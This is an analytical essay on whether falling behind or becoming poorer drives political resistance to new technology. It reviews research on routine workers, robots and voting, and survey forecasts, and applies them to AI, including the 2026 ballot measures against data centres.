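The best evidence that falling behind matters more than becoming poor comes from surveys that follow the same people for years. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer 2020) uses such surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study routine workers, who make up 25–30% of the workforce in rich democracies. Their occupations are shrinking, but many keep their jobs until they retire. Their incomes are fairly stable while other people's grow, so they are often relative losers without being absolute ones.

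Kurer compared workers who stayed in routine jobs with workers who left them by different paths, including unemployment. People who lose their jobs may already differ from those who don't, so the study gives extra weight to people who took a path that was unusual for someone like them. Suppose one in ten workers with a certain age, education and past vote loses a job. The method counts each worker who lost a job ten times and each of the others 10/9 times, so that both groups represent the same population.

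Staying in a threatened routine job raised support for conservative and especially right-wing populist parties, while unemployment and hardship did not. Kurer argues that people who stay in a declining occupation worry about their place in society, and that people who lose their jobs make economic demands instead. If so, more generous welfare payments may do little to reduce populist support. But the weighting adjusts only for differences that the surveys recorded. People who dislike change may be more likely both to stay in a job for decades and to vote for parties that promise to restore the past.

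The study also does not show which kind of decline these workers mind. They might resent that others have pulled ahead, or they might fear losing their own jobs later. The second motive is a fear of absolute loss, even though their incomes have not fallen yet.

An earlier version of the study, which Kurer presented in 2017, points to the second motive. Support for these parties faded as soon as voters left routine work, whether their new situation was better or worse. If a lower rank had driven these votes, workers who had moved into worse jobs should have been among the strongest supporters.

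Another possible reason why hardship seems to have so little effect is that poverty makes people just as angry as decline does but less likely to act on it. Häusermann (2019), in *Dualization and electoral realignment*, points out that unemployment and insecure work are most common among service workers, who mostly respond by not voting. Right-wing populist parties draw their strength from skilled and routine manufacturing workers, who have traditionally had secure jobs. This explanation would also fit the hand spinners.

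Later work has looked at other ways people can feel they have lost status. Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, use German household surveys to measure the gap between the status people expected growing up and the status they reached as adults. Someone can be disappointed by this standard while earning more than their parents. An electrician's daughter who expected to become an engineer and became a well-paid office clerk has not become poorer, and she may not have fallen behind her neighbours either.

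*Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (Abou-Chadi 2025) studies people who face a higher risk of unemployment or rising local rents. Both threaten their income and could also take away the job, neighbourhood and friends that give them a sense of worth. Europeans with a higher risk of unemployment are more likely to support the far right. This is consistent with Kurer on the importance of threats, but it makes absolute and relative loss harder to separate, since losing a job usually means losing both money and status.

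### Robots and elections

Frey and colleagues tested whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 American presidential election. They used each area's mix of industries to estimate how many robots it had gained. If 10% of an area's workers made cars, and carmakers nationally added 20 robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015, this raised the area's exposure by 2 robots per thousand workers. The average county's exposure rose by about 0.8.

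They then compared 3,108 counties, where the Republican share of the two-party vote rose by an average of 5.9 percentage points between 2012 and 2016. In simple comparisons, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with an extra rise of 0.5 to 2.0 points, depending on which other differences between counties they allowed for. For their preferred estimate, 1.3 points, they predicted each area's exposure to robots from its industries in 1980, so that recent local slumps could not distort the result. At that rate, robots explain about 1.1 of the 5.9 points in the average county.

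Frey and colleagues used this estimate to calculate what would have happened if firms had installed fewer robots in the years before the election.

| Growth in robot exposure, 2011–2015 | States that Clinton would have gained | Electoral votes, Trump–Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | none | 306–232 |
| 10% lower | Michigan | 290–248 |
| 75% lower | Michigan and Wisconsin | 280–258 |
| 95% lower | Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania | 260–278 |

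The last row is fragile because Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote. With the smallest of the simple estimates, 0.5 points per robot, she would have gained only Michigan and still lost the election. An alternative method that used European firms' robots to predict American ones gave larger estimates, but they became too imprecise to be useful once Frey and colleagues compared only counties in the same state. The study is fairly good evidence that robots shifted some votes, but it doesn't establish that they decided the election, since many other things could have been decisive in such a close contest.

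County results also cannot show whose votes changed. The change could have come from a welder who lost a job to a robot, a colleague who kept one, or a shopkeeper with fewer customers. The finding fits equally well with voters reacting to becoming poorer and with voters reacting to falling behind.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) measured how exposed individual voters in Western Europe were to robots. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market before automation, because a person's current job is a poor guide to exposure. Someone replaced by a robot may now drive a taxi, for example. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly robots were spreading in the person's country.

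People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, globalization and the feeling that one's status is under threat. Status is therefore probably not the only link between automation and these votes. The test is not conclusive, because surveys measure feelings such as status threat imperfectly, and the part they miss could explain the remaining association.

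In a 2019 working paper, Anelli and co-authors found that more exposed people thought their economic conditions were worse, were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. These findings and Kurer's can both be right, since exposed people include those who stayed in threatened jobs as well as those who lost them. But Kurer's study alone is not enough to conclude that money doesn't matter.

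### Did workers' status fall?

If a loss of status explains the growth of the radical right, surveys should show that workers feel lower in society than they used to. Oesch and Vigna (2021), in *A Decline in the Social Status of the Working Class?*, looked for this decline in surveys from 1987 to 2017 in Britain, Germany, Hungary, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. The surveys asked people to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder from the bottom of society to the top.

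Unskilled workers put themselves near the bottom in every country, as they had in the 1990s. Their average position stayed about the same in Britain, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland, and it may have risen in Germany and the United States. It fell most clearly in Hungary in the 1990s and in Norway after 2005. In most countries the gap between unskilled workers and the upper-middle class did not widen. Skilled workers slipped relative to the upper-middle class in a few countries, but outside Hungary and Poland the fall was at most 2.8 points on a 100-point scale.

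The most surprising result is from the United States, where wages stagnated or fell for men without college degrees, but workers' view of their own position stayed the same or rose. Oesch and Vigna suggest that people judge their position by comparing themselves with family, friends and colleagues. If everyone in a factory town becomes poorer together, they don't fall behind the people they know.

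Nolan and Weisstanner (2022), in *Rising income inequality and the relative decline in subjective social status*, partly agree. They found that the social status German and American workers reported did not fall in absolute terms, but they found some evidence that German workers' status fell relative to other classes. They also found large differences within the working class in both countries.

Kurer compares people who took different paths out of similar jobs, and a group of threatened workers can move to the right even if the average worker's view of their own status stays the same. Oesch and Vigna did check whether workers' answers had become more spread out, as they would if some workers were sinking while others rose, and in most countries they had not. Their evidence is therefore a serious problem for the claim that falling status explains the radical right's growth, but a much smaller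 one for the claim that threatened workers are more likely to support it.

Another question in the same surveys gives some support to the idea of decline. It asked people to compare the status of their job with that of the job their father had when they were teenagers. By 2009, unskilled workers in Britain, Germany, Hungary, Switzerland and the United States rated their jobs less favourably by this comparison than workers in the 1990s had. The trend is uncertain because the samples are small and the question appeared in only four rounds, but it fits Kurer and van Staalduinen's idea that people measure themselves against what they grew up expecting.

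Some people may also perceive a decline that did not happen. In Britain and the United States, people who think their group's standing used to be higher are more likely to support the radical right, according to research by Gest and colleagues that Oesch and Vigna cite. Oesch and Vigna's surveys suggest that many workers remember the past as better than they reported at the time. If people vote based on remembered losses, statistics on actual wages or status will predict their votes poorly.

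### Is a populist vote a vote against machines?

Most votes for populist parties are not clearly attempts to stop or restrict a technology. Trump made no promise to halt technological progress in 2016 and, according to Frey and colleagues, barely mentioned technology. They argue that his promise to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs implied limits on automation, since machines had taken many of those jobs, but they accept that few voters will have noticed this. His trade and immigration policies were much more explicit.

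One explanation is that people blame the wrong cause. *Misattributed blame* argues that hostility to globalization has economic roots, but people who lose out often misjudge what hurt them and so demand policies that do little to help. A worker whose tasks went to a machine may ask for tariffs. Tariffs can still slow automation by accident, but they could also speed it up, since they might lead a firm to bring production home and use robots for it.

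The form protest takes also depends on who organizes it. Piero Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that the decline of trade unions probably helps explain why distress over automation turned into right-wing votes. His team had not yet tested this idea but planned to. Early twentieth-century Sweden offers some support, since unions there gave workers another way to press their claims, but electrification also greatly increased those workers' bargaining power.

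In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 58% of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. People can express this opinion without giving anything up, and it did not become a major issue in the elections of that period. Voters may not have cared enough about it, or no politician may have been willing to campaign on it.

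Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether people would demand such policies if they understood the threat. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that telling people about automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it or reduce their opposition to globalization. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs. Lack of information therefore does not fully explain why people misplace the blame.

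An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects on different groups. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own jobs. Randomly chosen participants then read research findings on the likely effects of automation on work, which made them less worried. Reading them also shifted the policy preferences of different groups in opposite directions, depending on what they already believed about the future of work.

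In an experiment with about 4,300 American workers during the Covid-19 pandemic, however, changing people's beliefs about the threat of automation considerably affected their political preferences. The evidence is mixed, but most of the experiments found that information alone does little to create demand for new policies, and newer work on AI is consistent with that finding. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) describe AI as not yet a strongly polarizing issue in rich democracies, and UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that forecasts of AI's early arrival barely changed people's views on policy.

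These experiments are a weak test of what people do once they have lost something to a machine. Participants read a short text and answer questions a few minutes later, with their job and income unchanged. They may also see less reason to act because they think their own jobs are safer than jobs in general. The labourers of 1830 could see the machine that had taken their winter threshing work, and in parishes far from the factory towns they had little hope of other work.

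## What does the record imply for resistance to transformative AI?

A forecast of resistance to transformative AI depends on how likely AI is to make a large group poorer, and on how likely people are to resist if it does and if it does not. There will almost certainly be relative losers either way. If p is the chance that a large group becomes poorer, the chance of resistance, P(R), is

**P(R) = p × P(R given absolute loss) + (1 − p) × P(R given relative loss only)**

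The numbers in this table are invented.

| Chance of resistance if a large group becomes poorer | Chance of resistance if groups only fall behind | P(R) when p = 0.4 | P(R) when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If people resist almost as readily when they fall behind as when they become poorer, doubling p adds only 0.04 to the chance of resistance, P(R). If falling behind rarely provokes them, it adds 0.20. The increase is the change in p times the difference between how likely people are to resist in each situation. Estimates of p from past technologies range from 0.4 to 0.67, depending on which cases one counts. Moving across that range changes P(R) by about 0.03 if the difference is 0.1, and by about 0.13 if it is 0.5.

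The base rate of absolute loss therefore matters only to the extent that becoming poorer provokes more resistance than falling behind. Older cases suggest that it does. English labourers rioted against threshing machines mostly where they could not replace the lost income, while European routine workers who fell behind voted for populists but rarely tried to stop a technology. But hand spinners lost more than almost anyone and left little record of resistance, which is a reason not to put the chance of resistance after absolute loss too high.

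P(R) also depends on what R includes. A few local bans are much more likely than a national law that stops firms from replacing workers with AI, so forecasters should specify which one they are predicting.

### How AI may differ from earlier technologies

AI could displace workers faster than earlier machines did. Andrew Hall (2026), in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Retirement can shrink an occupation without layoffs only if the decline is slow. If one worker in forty retires each year, a Swedish occupation that shrank by a quarter over 28 years could have done so without anyone losing a job. An occupation that halved in five years would lose only about an eighth of its workers to retirement, so about three-quarters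 of the cut would fall on people who had expected to keep working.

A larger productivity gain could work in the other direction. In the task model, with the 30% cost saving estimated for robots, a group became poorer only if the share of its tasks that it lost was more than 1.15 times the average. If AI cut costs by 90%, the threshold would rise to 1.45 times the average, and fewer groups would cross it. The gaps between groups would be just as wide, because they depend on the share of tasks each group loses. A very productive AI would therefore lower p but still leave many relative losers. If chips and electricity stayed scarce, though, their owners would keep more of the gain, and p would be higher.

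AI also threatens people with more political influence. Hall cites Anthropic's data on how people use its AI model, Claude, which suggest that programmers, customer service agents and data entry clerks are among the most exposed, while cooks and mechanics are hardly exposed. Five states account for about half of American use of Claude but only 38% of the working-age population. Unlike the hand spinners, these workers can vote, and many live in cities where they could organize easily. This would make resistance more likely after an absolute loss. But Hall also cites the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, who argue that complex jobs are harder to automate completely because they combine many tasks, so simpler jobs might disappear first.

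Modern governments can also pay people who lose work, which governments in 1830 barely did. Transfers could lower p by keeping incomes from falling, but they may not replace everything a job provides. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only about a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay, and the rest mainly for the purpose, company or status. Most would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their current pay, but a fifth would refuse even 120% of it.

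If that fifth answered accurately, losing their jobs to AI would make them worse off even if the government replaced every dollar of lost pay. They would be absolute losers in welfare but not in income. But people's answers to a hypothetical offer may not match what they would do. Jacobs also found that workers who valued their jobs for more than the pay were especially likely to see politics as "rigged" if they expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. This is only a correlation, and pessimistic people may be gloomy about both AI and politics.

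### What forecasters expect

In May 2026, Hall made the most specific forecast of resistance. He expects a populist backlash to begin once unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. By backlash he means concrete demands for punitive policies, which is close to what resistance means here. He thought Americans were anxious about AI but had not reached that point. In a Fox News poll the month before, at most 1% had named AI as the country's most important issue. The bills on AI and work in state legislatures mostly dealt with modest matters such as employee monitoring.

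Hall calls the two-point figure arbitrary, but bases it on estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so two points would have been enough to reverse the 2024 presidential election. This is a reason to expect a government to lose office, but not to expect limits on AI, since voters have often punished governments for recessions without turning against machines. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the condition that people blame AI, and Hall does not estimate how likely that is. The estimates also come from ordinary recessions, when output and jobs fall together, whereas Hall expects AI to destroy jobs while the economy grows.

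Two points of unemployment is about 3.4 million Americans, well short of the 8.5 million who would make up a large group. But Hall has good reason to expect a reaction from more people than that. The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that economic slumps shift far more votes than the people directly affected could cast. Later research by Stephen Ansolabehere and co-authors suggests this is because people judge the economy by what happens to neighbours and others like them. If so, a loss too small to count towards p could still provoke resistance.

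Economists expect smaller changes than the AI companies do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, as well as AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The economists gave a 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050.

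| | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of output | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work (62.6% in 2025) | 58% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | about 5% | 6% |

About half of the fall to 55%, or roughly 10 million jobs, would be due to AI. That is more than the 8.5 million threshold, so these people would count as a large group of absolute losers if leaving work made them poorer. Some might instead stop working because they could afford to. Hall's trigger could miss both groups, because the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

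Economists were more confident that AI would produce relative losers. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, they expected the richest 10% of American households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 if progress was rapid, a share last seen in 1939. Output would more than double over that period. If wealth grew in line with output, the other 90% would still be richer than today unless their share of wealth more than halved.

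The same economists strongly favoured retraining for displaced workers but gave it only a 10% chance of happening. Fifty-seven percent of the public wanted a job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. A government that followed the economists' advice might therefore disappoint many voters.

These forecasts may already be too cautious. The survey closed in February 2026, and in November *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported an estimate by the research organization METR that AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed within a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. But Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed much more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Even assuming rapid progress, economists gave an 80% chance that between 45.5% and 61% of adults would be in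 the workforce in 2050.

Others expect AI to dominate politics whatever happens to unemployment. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, citing job losses but also AI's usefulness for hacking, engineering viruses and government surveillance. Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, expects anger about AI to reshape world politics more than anything else in the coming years. Neither gives a probability, so these forecasts are hard to combine with the formula, but people can oppose AI for McGuire's other reasons without losing income to it.

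### What surveys say about the two chances

Beliefs about who wins and loses from AI already shape which policies people want. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein et al.) reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, many of whom thought AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills instead of adding to them. These beliefs followed party lines. People who held them tended to favor resistance, preferring policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt.

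Anelli and co-authors found similar evidence in an experiment where they showed workers videos of AI doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed workers' support for AI regulation and taxes on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Prices may affect resistance to AI as much as jobs do. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to choose between scenarios in which AI or offshoring changed both prices and employment. People responded at least as strongly to prices as to jobs, and they preferred AI to offshoring. This suggests that many people would tolerate some job losses if AI made goods much cheaper. But if the first price change they connect with AI is a higher electricity bill, they may turn against it before anyone loses a job.

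Few people had acted on their opinions about AI by 2024. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States. Two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. About 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject, but only about 3% did so when given the chance on a public website. Of those who signed, 36% chose the petition for protecting workers from AI, or about 1% of all participants.

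Battiston and colleagues also showed some participants an invented politician's statement about AI. A pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points, while optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. The researchers think this helps explain why politicians had avoided the subject. Politicians in the United States soon stopped avoiding it, and candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in 2026.

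Using AI might make people less hostile to it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) asked 1,041 British adults in July 2023 to do three work tasks, and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. Those encouraged did not think their own jobs were at greater risk, and became less likely to want the government to limit AI. They also moved to the left on social policy, perhaps because they expected AI to hurt others. But in the United States, a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found that people were using AI more and liking it less. Attitudes after half an hour with a helpful tool are probably a poor guide to attitudes after several years of using it.

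### Has AI made a large group poorer yet?

There is no good evidence that AI had produced absolute losers by the middle of 2026. The clearest warning sign comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Older workers in the same occupations were barely affected. Wages in those jobs rose, which suggests that firms were keeping experienced people and hiring fewer beginners.

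Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danish workers, but it was no larger in firms that had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused much of it. Karger and colleagues' review also cites a finding that the mix of American occupations had stayed broadly stable. Hall adds that recent graduates' unemployment rate overtook the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

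In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. An AI company has an interest in saying this, but Anthropic's chief executive had been predicting the opposite.

Averages could still miss losses. A graduate who would have become a programmer but never gets hired is a counterfactual loser who doesn't appear in data on programmers' wages. Twenty-two-year-olds also have little past income to lose, so they hardly fit the definition of absolute losers. Even if AI caused the whole 13% decline, the young people affected would be far fewer than 5% of the workforce.

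### Resistance in 2026

AI met resistance anyway. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 40 that went against the industry. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, where five towns banned all data centres and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts of power. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

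Opposition to data centres had spread well beyond a few towns, which made it harder for companies to avoid by building elsewhere. By July, local opponents had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars (Brookings, *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, 2026). That month New York became the first state to pause data centre construction when its governor imposed a one-year halt (Drudge Retort, *How Public Opinion Is Turning Against AI*, 2026). After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans might affect about 45% of the capacity that companies planned to add in the United States (Hashim, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

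These votes and orders meet the definition of resistance, since people acted together to restrict something AI depends on, but they did not limit what AI may do at work. An office worker can vote on whether a data centre goes up nearby, but not on whether an insurance company buys software. Threshing machines were similarly within reach of angry labourers.

It is harder to say whether AI affected who won seats in Congress on the same day. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' large victory partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This can't be compared directly with the 1% in April's Fox News poll, which asked people to name the single most important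 issue themselves, while voters in the exit poll could call many things a major factor.

Campaign spending is also weak evidence of opinion about AI. A network of groups funded by the AI industry lost all three competitive races it entered, and all 11 candidates whom two other groups attacked because they saw them as close to the industry lost. But most of those 11 were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House. The groups that Anthropic funded to promote AI safety supported candidates of both parties, and their Democrats won while most of their Republicans lost, as one would expect if voters were choosing a party. The ballot measures are better evidence because people could vote on them without choosing a party.

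### Why did people act before they had lost anything?

Voters in the data centre contests raised mostly local concerns. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the economic effects of AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes pollution and utility bills, and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting such projects for years.

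A higher electricity bill is an absolute loss, though a small one. If a household with an income of $60,000 pays $20 a month more for power and nothing else changes, its real income falls by 0.4%. A data centre that raised bills this much would make a whole region slightly poorer without replacing any workers. These losses would not appear in wage and job data, because real wages are usually calculated with national price indexes.

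Some observers think opposition to data centers reflects broader worries. Brookings' article from July describes land-use fights as a proxy for anxiety about AI's effects on jobs and daily life. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* points to inequality and to anger at technology billionaires with close ties to politicians. Hall cites the writer Matthew Yglesias's contrary view that much of the opposition comes from people who simply do not want large buildings near their homes.

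The polls partly support the proxy explanation. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), in October about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities. Dislike of a nearby building can explain only the difference between the two figures. But people might oppose data centres everywhere because they use so much power and water.

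The same poll found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, while 50% thought it was good for them personally. Many critics of AI therefore do not see themselves as losers so far. The table shows the dangers they had in mind.

| Possible consequence of AI | Share of Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| AI eliminates many jobs | 65% |
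| People lose the ability to make their own decisions | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

More people in the poll saw a high risk of job losses than of rising inequality. The difference was largest among Republicans. A majority of them expected job losses, but only 36% saw a high risk of more inequality. This fits the idea that becoming poorer worries people more than falling behind others, but the poll did not measure what would make them act.

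Fear of catastrophe is a separate motive, and it has become widespread. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Roser compared five surveys with random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In an October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

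This fear may produce national restrictions sooner than job losses do. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that requires safety standards, testing and government approval for the most powerful AI models. The bill would need President Trump's signature, which is uncertain. Such a law would count as resistance under the definition used here, but it would address danger and might do nothing to stop AI from replacing workers.

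### What 2026 changes in the forecast

The formula leaves out resistance that has nothing to do with anyone's income. Let q be the chance that people resist for such reasons alone, and let E be the chance of resistance that the formula gives. If the two are independent, the total chance is

**P(R) = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − E)**

Suppose the chance of resistance is 0.8 after an absolute loss and 0.3 after a relative loss, and q is 0.5. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 then lifts P(R) from 0.75 to 0.85. If q were 0, the same change would lift it from 0.50 to 0.70. The higher q is, the less the history of wages affects P(R). Local action against data centres has already happened, so P(R) for it is 1 whatever the value of p.

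p still matters for laws that restrict the use of AI at work. Americans have not yet pushed hard for these laws, nor have large numbers of them lost work to AI. Hall's forecast that backlash would come only after unemployment was wrong about data centres, which he mentioned but treated as only one part of the issue, and it remains untested for workplace restrictions.

The motives are probably linked, too. If AI displaces many workers, they will find campaign groups, experienced organizers and sympathetic politicians already in place. One of the groups that targeted candidates in 2026 got its money from AI-industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors, educated workers of the kind AI may threaten. The Luddites faced a hostile state and had no vote, whereas workers displaced in 2030 could join a movement that has already won elections. Resistance after an absolute loss is therefore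 probably more likely with AI than it was with earlier machines.

### The optimists' case

Optimists doubt that AI will create many lasting losers. The blog post *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment* (Polemic Paine, 2026) points out that about nine in ten working Americans farmed in 1790 and fewer than 2% do now, yet mass idleness did not follow. A farmer in 1790 could not have imagined the jobs that replaced farm work. On this view, people who build a technology are good judges of what it can do but poor judges of how others will live with it. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026) likewise takes history as evidence that technology makes lives better.

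This is a good argument against permanent mass unemployment, but a weaker one against resistance. The move out of farming took more than two centuries, so most of it happened as children chose different jobs from their parents. Even so, it left losers, as the studies of tractors found. Polemic Paine was replying to Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and thinks that by late 2027 AI may equal top specialists in nearly all fields. If Lin is even roughly right, most of those affected will be in the middle of their careers.

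Optimists have better evidence that resistance may fade. Americans told pollsters in 2017 that they wanted limits on automation, and no strong movement followed. Economists expect unemployment to rise only a little even if AI progress is rapid. If Magistro and colleagues are right, voters would care as much about cheaper goods and services as about jobs. AI companies could also address some of the anger about data centres relatively cheaply. If they paid for the power plants and lines they need, and visibly kept household bills from rising, they would remove one of opponents' most common complaints.

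That would do little for people who object to AI because they fear for human survival or distrust the billionaires who build it. Their opposition does not depend on wages, so it could persist even if the optimists are right about the economy.
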